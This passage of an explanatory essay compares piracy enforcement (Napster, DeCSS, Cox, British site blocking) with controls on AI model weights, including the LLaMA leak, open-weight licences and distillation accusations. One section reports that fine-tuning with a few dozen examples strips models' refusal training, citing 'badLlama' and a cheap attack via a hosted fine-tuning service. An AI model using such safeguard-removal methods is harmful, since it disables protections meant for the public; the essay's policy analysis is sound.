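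Napster, which opened in 1999, kept an index of songs on its own servers, while the songs themselves were on its users' computers. A user's computer sent each search to Napster's servers, which replied with the address of someone who had the song, and the two computers then connected directly. According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, the courts used this central index by ordering Napster to refuse searches for certain artists, and later to keep all copyrighted music out of the index. Users left as the catalogue shrank, and Napster closed its service in July 2001.

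Gnutella, another early network, had no central index. A user's computer passed a search to a few others, which passed it on until it reached somebody with the file. Nobody ran the network, and anyone could write software for it.

BitTorrent, which spread from about 2003, completely separates copying files from searching for them. It splits a large file into pieces, and each person downloading the file passes on the pieces they already have while collecting the rest. To join, a user needs only a torrent, a tiny file that identifies the pieces and helps the computer find other people who have them. The BitTorrent software has no catalogue of its own, so courts had no single index to close. Independent websites list torrents instead, and the best known is The Pirate Bay. Swedish police seized its servers in 2006, but the site was back within days.

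Copyright owners won one more important case in 2005, when the Supreme Court held Grokster, which distributed a file-sharing program, liable for its users' copying. Grokster had actively encouraged the copying, for example by marketing the program to Napster's users. Companies learned not to advertise piracy, but the ruling did not affect software whose makers had never encouraged it, however many people used that software to copy films.

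### A home-recording law that missed the MP3 player

Congress had tried to limit digital copying before it became widespread by passing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Lawmakers were thinking of digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of copies. The Act required manufacturers to pay a royalty on each recorder and build in a system that let people copy an original recording but not a copy of it.

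In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that stored about an hour of music as MP3 files. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade association, sued under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 because the Rio lacked the copy-control system the Act required and Diamond paid no royalty. A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in *RIAA v. Diamond* (1999). The Act covered devices that copied from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object such as a CD or tape that held essentially only sound. The Rio copied from a computer's hard disk, which also holds programs and documents. The computer was exempt too, because people don't buy computers mainly to record music. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the Act by having the music pass through a computer first.

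Like the definition of an autodialer, this one clearly became outdated, and it took only seven years. The outdated definition probably had little effect on piracy, though. The Rio could not send its files to another device, so a limit on copies of copies would have changed nothing. The labels lost some royalties, but the copying that hurt them took place on computers, which Congress had chosen to leave out of the law.

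### The ban on breaking copy protection

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, and making or distributing tools for breaking them. The law applies regardless of the kind of machine involved.

Film studios relied on such a lock for DVDs. It scrambled the film, and only players with a licensed key could unscramble it. But every DVD player had to contain a key, including software players on home computers. In 1999 programmers including Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, extracted a key from a software player and published DeCSS, a short program that unscrambled DVDs.

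The studios won in court the following year, when a judge in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting the code or linking to it. But the code had already spread to other websites and newsgroups, and Biddle and colleagues note that people wore it on T-shirts. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. By then a conviction would not have reduced the supply of DeCSS, because anyone could replace a deleted copy in seconds for free.

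The ban worked better on businesses. An American company, 321 Studios, sold DVD-copying software through ordinary shops until courts ordered it to stop, and it closed in 2004. DVDs sold very well even though their copy protection had been broken. Most customers never looked for a program like DeCSS, and in the early 2000s films were too large for most people to download conveniently.

### One unprotected copy

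Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, presented a general explanation of such failures in 2002. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will be able to copy it.
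2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to each other.

If all three hold, copies can spread once a single person breaks the copy protection. Most customers may be unable to break it themselves, but they can get a copy from someone who has broken it. *DarkNet* (2002), on the blog Freedom to Tinker, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

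A little arithmetic shows how quickly the odds turn against the publisher. Suppose each person who receives a work has a probability *q* of releasing an unprotected copy, independently of the others. With *N* recipients, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If *q* is one in 100,000 and a million people buy the film, this chance is more than 99.99 percent. If only 50 people have a copy, it is about 0.05 percent.

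Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. The distinction matters for AI models, since a developer may publish a model's weights or keep them private.

Biddle and colleagues also thought that copies would spread better under some conditions than others. A darknet needs a way to get works in, a network to carry them, storage, devices to play them on, and a way to search. Technical progress was making most of these cheaper every year, but a search index covering everyone's files was vulnerable to legal attack. Without one, people would share mainly with friends, classmates and colleagues. If those circles didn't overlap, even weak copy protection would work well, because each circle would have to break it separately. But most people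 belong to several circles, so Biddle and colleagues expected popular works to spread between them anyway.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised publishers to compete with piracy on convenience and price. A song sold with copy protection was worth less to the buyer than the pirated version, because the pirated version would play on any device. Stronger protection could therefore reduce legal sales.

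### Suing the people who shared files

Gnutella and similar networks had no operator to sue, but they did not hide their users. Anyone on the network could see the internet address of a computer that was offering a song, and the internet provider could match that address to a customer's account. This made infringers easier to identify than spammers, though the account holder was sometimes a parent or flatmate of the person responsible. A tiny fraction of Gnutella's users supplied most of the files, while many others only downloaded, so the main suppliers were obvious targets.

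The record labels started suing individuals in September 2003. By the end of 2008 they had sued or threatened about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

The average risk was nevertheless small. If 20 million Americans shared files over those five years and a typical settlement cost $4,000, the expected penalty per person was

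(35,000 ÷ 20,000,000) × $4,000 = $7

Shavell's condition implies that only people who valued five years of free music at less than $7 should have stopped. The lawsuits deterred more people than that, presumably because they were in the news and because cautious people fear a large loss even when it is unlikely. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) summarises the research. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2006 that the legal threats made people less inclined to share files, but that most of the music remained available. The darknet argument predicts this continued availability, since the remaining sharers could supply everyone.

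Other countries also tried to frighten users. After Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to take file sharers to court, music sales rose by 36 percent, but they fell back to their old level after six months because enforcement was lax. Digital music sales in France rose by about 25 percent after the country began sending warnings and threatening to penalize people who ignored them. A study of similar laws in six countries found no effect on cinema takings.

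Lawsuits against users could therefore increase legal sales, at least for a while, but they were expensive and made the labels look like bullies. The American labels ended the campaign in 2008, and Danaher and colleagues observe that political support for such measures has since declined elsewhere too.

### Cox and the duties of internet providers

The labels then turned to the companies that connected file sharers to the internet. Under the 1998 Act's safe harbour, an internet provider could avoid liability for its customers' copying if, among other things, it had a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat offenders. To qualify, websites that stored users' files had to remove infringing ones when a copyright owner complained.

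Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, did little to earn this protection. MarkMonitor, a company working for the labels, looked for internet addresses that were sharing their music and sent Cox 163,148 notices in two years, according to Milne's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox warned customers and suspended some of them, but Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* reports that it terminated only 32, or one for about every 5,100 notices. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that a Cox manager in charge of piracy compliance had told his team to "F the DMCA".

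Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion the next year, almost $100,000 for each of just over 10,000 songs. In 2024 an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount. It agreed with the jury that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because Cox had kept serving customers it knew would use their connections to infringe. But it rejected the jury's other ground for liability, that Cox had profited directly from the piracy, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online.

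On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed what was left of the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intends the infringement. Under his opinion, copyright owners can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged people to infringe, as Grokster did, or tailored its service to infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Cox had never promoted infringement, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

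Lower courts had long used a looser test, under which a company could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the decision seems to reject that test. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, argue that the majority mischaracterised precedent and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent". Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the Court had gone too far. In her view, internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", so they have little reason to keep their side of the 1998 bargain.

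She is probably right about the incentive. A provider that cuts off a customer loses a monthly fee, and it now risks almost nothing by keeping the customer. American phone carriers risk much more, because the FCC can bar them from the network for ignoring illegal calls. But disconnection is a crude remedy. An internet address identifies a household or a business, and cutting it off also disconnects everyone there who did nothing wrong. Congress could write a narrower duty into the Copyright Act, which has never specified when one party is liable for another's infringement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling also protects other companies whose customers infringe, including AI firms.

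### Closing sites and blocking them

Copyright owners can also take action against pirate sites. The results depend partly on whether a site stores files or only links to files stored elsewhere.

Megaupload, a service that stored files for people to download, held more than 25 petabytes, most of it pirated, when the US government shut it down in 2012. Replacing that much material was slow and expensive, and thousands of links on other sites stopped working. Danaher and Smith found that the film studios' digital revenues rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent after the shutdown. By contrast, when the German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular site that only linked to films, people moved to other pirate sites, new ones appeared, and legal viewing did not increase. Megaupload had a higher replacement cost than Kino.to, in the sense used earlier for spammers' bank accounts.

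Courts can rarely shut down a site in a country that won't cooperate, but they can order internet providers in their own country to block it. The provider's servers then stop looking up the site's address. The site stays online, and users can get around the block by using another pirate site, a copy of the blocked one under a new name, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

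Britain has used site-blocking orders since 2011, and Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking. The six largest internet providers, which served 98 percent of the market, blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014.

The researchers could not simply compare legal viewing before and after each round, because Netflix and its rivals were growing anyway. Nor was there a group of British users whom the blocks didn't cover. Instead they compared people according to how much they had used the sites that were about to disappear. If blocking had an effect, it should have been largest among the heaviest users of those sites and absent among people who never visited them. In simplified form, the model for 2014 was

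change in log(visits to paid sites) = common trend + *β* × (earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites)

where *β* measures the effect of the blocks. The data came from 24,620 people who had agreed to let a market research company record their browsing from August 2014 to February 2015. Danaher and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.0104. For a person who used to visit the blocked sites ten times a month, this means about 11 percent more visits to paid streaming sites than the trend alone would have produced.

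Because of privacy rules, the researchers received the 2012 and 2013 data as averages for ten groups of users rather than as individual records, so the results for those years are less precise. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80 percent or more in nearly every group in both years, and by 88 percent overall in 2014.

| Round | Sites blocked | Effect on other pirate sites | Effect on visits to VPN sites | Effect on visits to paid streaming sites |
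|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 | More visits to other torrent sites | Increase | No lasting increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, no fall for torrent sites | Increase | 8% increase |
| November 2014 | 53 | Fewer visits | No clear change | 7% to 12% increase |

The percentages apply only to people who had used the blocked sites, about a quarter of the panel. These people had made few visits to paid sites before the blocks, so the increase was only 0.16 to 0.25 visits a month per person, or one every four to six months. The researchers estimate that the 2014 blocks brought the streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers in Great Britain. By comparison, Netflix alone gained 1.9 million subscribers in the United Kingdom between 2014 and 2015.

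The simple averages for 2014 also show a less consistent pattern than the estimate suggests. Visits to paid sites rose by nearly half among people who had hardly used the blocked sites, but by less than a fifth among those who had used them five to 50 times a month. They tripled among the 122 heaviest users. People joined and left the panel, so these averages don't follow the same individuals, a problem the statistical model handles better. Still, those 122 users, half a percent of the panel, may account for much of the effect.

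### Why the number of sites mattered

Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference between blocking one site and blocking many. The later rounds may have frightened people by showing that the authorities were serious, or they may have made piracy more trouble. Most users of a single blocked site already know another, but when 19 are blocked, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk infecting their computer.

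The 2013 results favour the second explanation. Frightened users should have cut back on every kind of piracy, but visits fell for cyberlockers, which nobody had blocked, and not for torrent sites. Many of the blocked sites had been catalogues of links to cyberlockers, so their users could no longer find the files. This fits Biddle and colleagues' earlier claim that search was the part of the system that lawyers could damage.

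However, the rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay. By late 2013 many more people knew about paid streaming and could turn to it when a pirate site was blocked. The study can't separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal services.

Later results don't show a simple relationship between the number of sites blocked and the increase in legal viewing. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a follow-up study of India and Brazil by Danaher and other researchers. Visits to legal sites rose by 8.1 percent after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, by 3.1 percent after it blocked another 173 in 2020, and by 5.2 percent after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. Britain's earlier block on 19 sites had worked about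 as well as India's block on 380. In Brazil, visits to unblocked pirate sites also increased.

All these studies covered only a few months. In Britain the researchers followed people for three months after each round, and acknowledge that the effect may fade as people discover other pirate sites and come to trust them. The effects of closing Kino.to were indeed short-lived, and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites found a similar relapse. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because few people stay in a browsing panel long enough. Regular new orders might keep the effect going, as repeated complaints did against counterfeit software sellers, but nobody has measured this.

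The film industry helped to pay for the research through the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' lobby group, which campaigns for site blocking around the world. The association has given several million dollars to the Carnegie Mellon University programme that the study was part of, including about $1 million a year recently. The gifts come without conditions, and Danaher has said that he is free to publish whatever he finds. The finding that the Pirate Bay block did not increase legal viewing is some reassurance, because the studios were unlikely to welcome it. A long study by researchers with no such connection would still be better.

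### Site blocking in the United States

American lawmakers avoided site blocking for more than a decade after mass protests defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012. In September 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills within ten days of each other that would let federal courts order internet companies to block foreign pirate sites. The companies would have to comply even though, after the Cox decision, they are rarely liable for what their customers copy.

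Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* compares the American Copyright Protection Act with the DEFEND IP Act. The American Copyright Protection Act would cover internet providers and VPNs with at least 100,000 American users. The DEFEND IP Act would cover internet providers with as few as 50,000 subscribers, but not services that only provide VPNs. The American Copyright Protection Act also defines pirate sites more broadly. A site could qualify even if it had a limited legitimate business, while the DEFEND IP Act requires that a site have no commercially significant use other than infringement.

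The British figures suggest that leaving out VPNs would not have mattered much in 2014. The tracking software ran on people's own computers, so it recorded visits to blocked sites even when people used a VPN. Since recorded visits fell by 88 percent, at most 12 percent of the earlier traffic could have continued through VPNs. People may be more familiar with VPNs now.

Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) argues that earlier proposals failed because they threatened free speech and lacked due process, and that the DEFEND IP Act avoids this by sending every order through a court. *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discusses the other bill, the American Copyright Protection Act. Mullin regards site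 blocking itself as a deeply flawed idea that would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Site blocking also risks harming lawful sites blocked by mistake, which Danaher and colleagues did not try to measure. The American Copyright Protection Act would allow compensation of up to $250,000 if a copyright owner's error caused such a mistake, while the DEFEND IP Act provides none.

### Licensed supply or enforcement?

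Visits to pirate sites fell by 14 percent in 2025, the steepest fall MUSO has recorded since 2020. The change varied widely between industries.

| Type of content | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −14% |
| Publishing | 66.4 | 65.8 | −1% |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −31% |
| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −25% |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40% |
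| All | 216.3 | 185.6 | −14% |

A visit is one session on a pirate site. Somebody might watch a single episode or download thousands of songs in one visit, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean less copying. The figures also leave out paid pirate television services, which people watch through an app or a box, so some of the fall may be a move from free to paid piracy. The European Union's intellectual property office reports a similar decline in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026), from 10.2 visits a month per internet user in 2023 to 9.2 in 2024. But the office uses MUSO's data, so this is not an independent check.

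MUSO attributes the pattern mainly to how easily and cheaply people can get the same works legally. A music subscription offers almost every song for a monthly fee. Television programmes are split among competing services, and some reach other countries late. In publishing, nearly three quarters of visits to pirate sites are for manga (Japanese comics), which fans often translate before any licensed version appears.

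The longer history of music supports this explanation. Danaher and colleagues cite a figure showing that recorded-music revenues fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, a period that included the lawsuits against Napster, Grokster and thousands of listeners. The labels had also put copy protection on the songs they sold online, but had largely dropped it by 2009. Streaming services then offered something more convenient than piracy at a price many people would pay, much as Biddle and colleagues had recommended. Music now attracts a tenth as many pirate visits as television.

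But licensed supply does not explain changes within a single year well. Legal music streaming was already well established in 2024 and did not improve by 40 percent afterwards. It was just as available between 2021 and 2023, when music piracy partly recovered. Television accounts for the largest share of the total fall in visits, although MUSO describes the legal television market as fractured. Film piracy may also have dropped because the Hollywood strikes of 2023 delayed productions, which left fewer big releases to pirate in 2025.

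MUSO gives enforcement some of the credit. Britain fell from fourth to ninth place for television piracy, and the company thinks this probably reflects the country's long use of site blocking. MUSO sells protection to copyright owners, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. But in its own figures, the American share of all visits fell from 12.33 to 10.24 percent, which means that American visits dropped by 29 percent, from about 26.7 billion to 19 billion. That was twice the worldwide rate of decline, even though the United States still had no site-blocking law. Enforcement could have contributed through the closure of sites abroad, but blocking by American internet providers did not.

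Site blocking and licensed services probably depend on each other. Blocking makes piracy less convenient, but this helps copyright owners only if users have a legal alternative. For example, several large pirate manga sites grew quickly in early 2025 and then ran into enforcement or other disruption, yet visits to pirate publishing sites ended the year less than 1 percent lower. Many of the readers wanted translations that nobody was selling, so they found another pirate site.

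## Controls on model weights

An AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell only the model's answers, whereas a film studio has to give its work to millions of customers, any of whom may copy it. A hosted model may therefore have millions of users while only a few people have access to its weights. Biddle and colleagues limited their darknet argument to works that reach large, anonymous audiences, so it covers weights that leak to the public or that the developer publishes, but not weights that stay secret.

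### Guarding a secret file

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping an advanced model's weights in very few places, such as the data centre where the developer trained it and perhaps a few others. The number of places matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the file, independently of the others. With five locations, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

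1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5 percent

If each of 200 locations had an independent 1 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 87 percent. Nobody knows the real odds, and the risks are probably not independent, because a capable thief will look for the weakest site.

Security also has to withstand insiders, because guards and locked doors don't stop employees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends enforcing it in hardware. Gomes describes several designs that use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other software on the same machine cannot read. An administrator could then run a model without being able to copy its weights. However, most of these sealed areas are on ordinary processors, and in tests that Gomes cites, AI models ran about 12 times faster on specialised chips. In current systems, data also travels unencrypted between the two kinds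 of processor. The method is practical for small models, but not yet for the largest ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have promised to protect their model weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Protection against the strongest states could take many years to build, according to a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

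As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy has no reason to announce a theft and the victim may not notice it.

A government that stole a model might keep it to itself. The theft could erase years of a rival's technological lead, and the government could remove the model's safeguards, but only one more party would have the model. Unlike a leak onto the internet, the theft would give criminals nothing unless the government passed the file on.

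### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. LLaMA had beaten GPT-3, a well-known OpenAI model, on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Meta screened the recipients, but *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan, a public, anonymous forum, a week after the release.

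The package spread through BitTorrent, and users also uploaded the model to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models. Meta responded as a record label would, by sending takedown requests under copyright law.

One takedown request, dated 20 March, concerned llama-dl, a GitHub project for downloading the model. Meta (2023) told GitHub that all or most of other users' copies of the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* later pointed out that Meta was using copyright to protect its own model while arguing against the same law for everyone else.

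Meta's letter to GitHub could not recover the weights, because GitHub had no control over the people sharing them through BitTorrent. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the developer cannot limit how fast someone else's copy runs or restore safeguards that a user has removed. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, add that the developer cannot update or repair the copies. The provider of a hosted model can do all of this.

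Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards with a little more training, called fine-tuning. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) put the cost at less than $200 and mention "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without any of its original safeguards.

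Gomes objects that hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI could inspect the training examples, change the service or close the account. Meta can't do any of this when somebody runs Llama on their own computer.

### Are licences enforceable?

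Most developers attach a licence to the weights they publish. The licence for Llama 3.2 lists forbidden uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that allows downloading and fine-tuning. Makers of large consumer products have to credit the model, and companies that earn a lot from reselling access need a separate agreement.

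A software licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so the owner can grant permission on conditions and withdraw it from anyone who breaks them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that this approach probably won't work for weights, because in most cases nobody owns a copyright in them.

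American copyright protects only what a human author has created. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images that people made by typing instructions to an AI system, because the system determined how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think engineers have about as little control over individual weights as those people had over their images. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably one, since they determine how a model turns an input into an output.

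A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But developers usually don't own that data, and they collect and filter most of it automatically. Henderson and Lemley present all this as the likely result, not settled law.

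Without copyright, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If one person downloads a model under its licence and gives a copy to a friend, the contract doesn't bind the friend, who never agreed to it.

Other laws don't fill the gap. The ban on breaking copy protection doesn't help, because published weights have no copy protection. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the main US hacking statute has not covered the misuse of material that a person may lawfully access. Trade secret law doesn't protect the weights once the developer has published them.

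When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. But a legal threat can work without a lawsuit. In May 2026 a project called Heretic withdrew its modified Llama models after receiving a notice on Meta's behalf, according to a Reddit post republished in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Meta could find Heretic's developers, who were identifiable like the merchants who obeyed the spam law.

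Henderson and Lemley don't regret that most licences are weak. They note that developers also use licences to restrict competition and research, and they think legislators rather than companies should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### How far the comparison with piracy goes

Model weights are as easy to copy as films. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which is a long but practical download. Weights can also be stored on a server in a country that ignores American court orders.

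American law can't easily stop downloads of model weights even inside the United States. Stout explains that putting a foreign company on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, restricts what Americans may supply to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can get for free. The president's emergency economic powers don't cover informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The Biden administration's short-lived export controls on weights covered only closed models, and Just Security expects that controls on open ones would let many copies through.

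Site blocking would probably work less well on model weights than it did on films. Each block is another nuisance for people who watch pirated films because they have to keep finding a working site, whereas someone who wants a particular model needs to download it only once.

The comparison is weaker for the source of the files. Anyone with a DVD and a copying program could supply a pirate network, but few organisations can develop a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would need to reach only those organisations. They are known and have assets to lose, so under Shavell's condition a fine could deter them. California nearly adopted such a rule in a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. Nobel and colleagues explain that the bill would have required safety certifications that developers of the most advanced open-weight models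 couldn't provide, because they can't control copies after release.

Attribution, the hardest part of spam enforcement, is therefore easy for model weights. Jurisdiction is harder, because several of the companies that publish the most capable weights are Chinese. An American rule would stop American developers from publishing weights, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 would remain available.

Large models are also expensive to run. A pirated film plays on any laptop, but the chips that run a model normally have to hold all its weights in memory. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs at least

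1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5

or 20 chips, each of which costs tens of thousands of dollars. That rules out most casual users. A criminal group could rent the chips by the hour, but it would then depend on an intermediary, a cloud company that could check its customers.

This protection weakens over time. People can already run smaller or compressed models on home computers. According to Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs keep falling, abilities that now need a rack of chips will need much less hardware in a few years.

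Weights also lose value faster than films do. A film from 2003 is still just as watchable, but few people would now choose the LLaMA of 2023. An old model also doesn't let a thief build the next one, so a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data.

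But obsolescence protects a developer's sales more than it protects the public. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model appears. The danger falls only if the hospital improves its defences, perhaps with the help of the better model.

Keeping weights secret delays public access to a given level of ability only until open models reach it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average. In July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 scored 57 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the strongest closed model. The delay therefore seems to be months rather than years.

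Gomes compares controls on model weights to the failed encryption controls of the 1990s. He writes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because people can copy them as they copied encryption software, whereas inspectors can trace physical equipment such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

Gomes is right about how weights spread, but they are much harder to create than encryption software. A programmer who read about an encryption method could write a program that used it. Someone who reads about how a company trained a model still needs data, money and thousands of chips to produce the weights. Until someone publishes its weights, a leading model is more like a centrifuge plant than encryption software. This supports Gomes's conclusion that governments should pay more attention to hardware, but it also means that rules for developers before publication could work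 better than the encryption controls did.

Gomes also warns that restricting open models could push users towards unmonitored tools and foreign providers. He supports this with indirect evidence, a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans, but not that a ban on open weights would increase the total risk.

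### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone obtaining its weights. A developer sends a hosted model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model, which has different weights, to respond similarly. Many AI companies do this with their own models, but doing it to a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

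Anthropic explains in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a company with few chips can use it to build a better model than its hardware would otherwise allow. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers can get within a few months of American ones this way, but not overtake them.

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of copying one of Anthropic's leading models. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote. He alleged that Moonshot had run an industrial-scale operation on a platform designed to avoid detection and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that a Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before and attributed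 K3's progress to the company's own design. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded".

According to Stout and ComplexDiscovery, Kratsios's posts gave a conclusion and some details of the method, but no account records or logs that outsiders could check. Several AI researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distil on that scale between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion. However, Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has the records to know this, but it also competes with Moonshot. The earlier disclosure makes the new accusation more believable, but it does not show that K3 depended on Fable.

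The numbers also suggest why distillation is hard to stop:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could have as many with a chatbot in a month or two. No single account needs to look suspicious, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, much as investigators had to link spam messages to a common sender. Closing an account achieves little if it is easy to open another. Providers could make accounts harder to replace by requiring proof of identity or a verified payment method, though honest customers would have to put up with the checks too.

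Stout thinks the providers should do this work, because they can see payments, connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. They also have more reason to act than the phone carriers that earn money from robocalls, because a distiller pays for access but uses it to build a rival product.

The law offers providers less help. They generally don't own their models' answers, and many give users whatever rights exist in them. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, but a company that gets the answers from someone else has not agreed to the provider's terms. Henderson and Lemley write that American courts may refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect. Providers are also awkward plaintiffs because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission.

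Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export blacklisting for distillation that amounts to theft. Those measures could hurt a company that needs American customers or suppliers, but they wouldn't remove what its model has already learned.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. By then officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shared an open letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed the first version, and the total reached 77 within days. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed later, but Anthropic and Amazon did not.

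The letter's signatories argue that open models strengthen competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They accept action against unlawful distillation if the rules are narrow. Many of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and some of the others publish weights.

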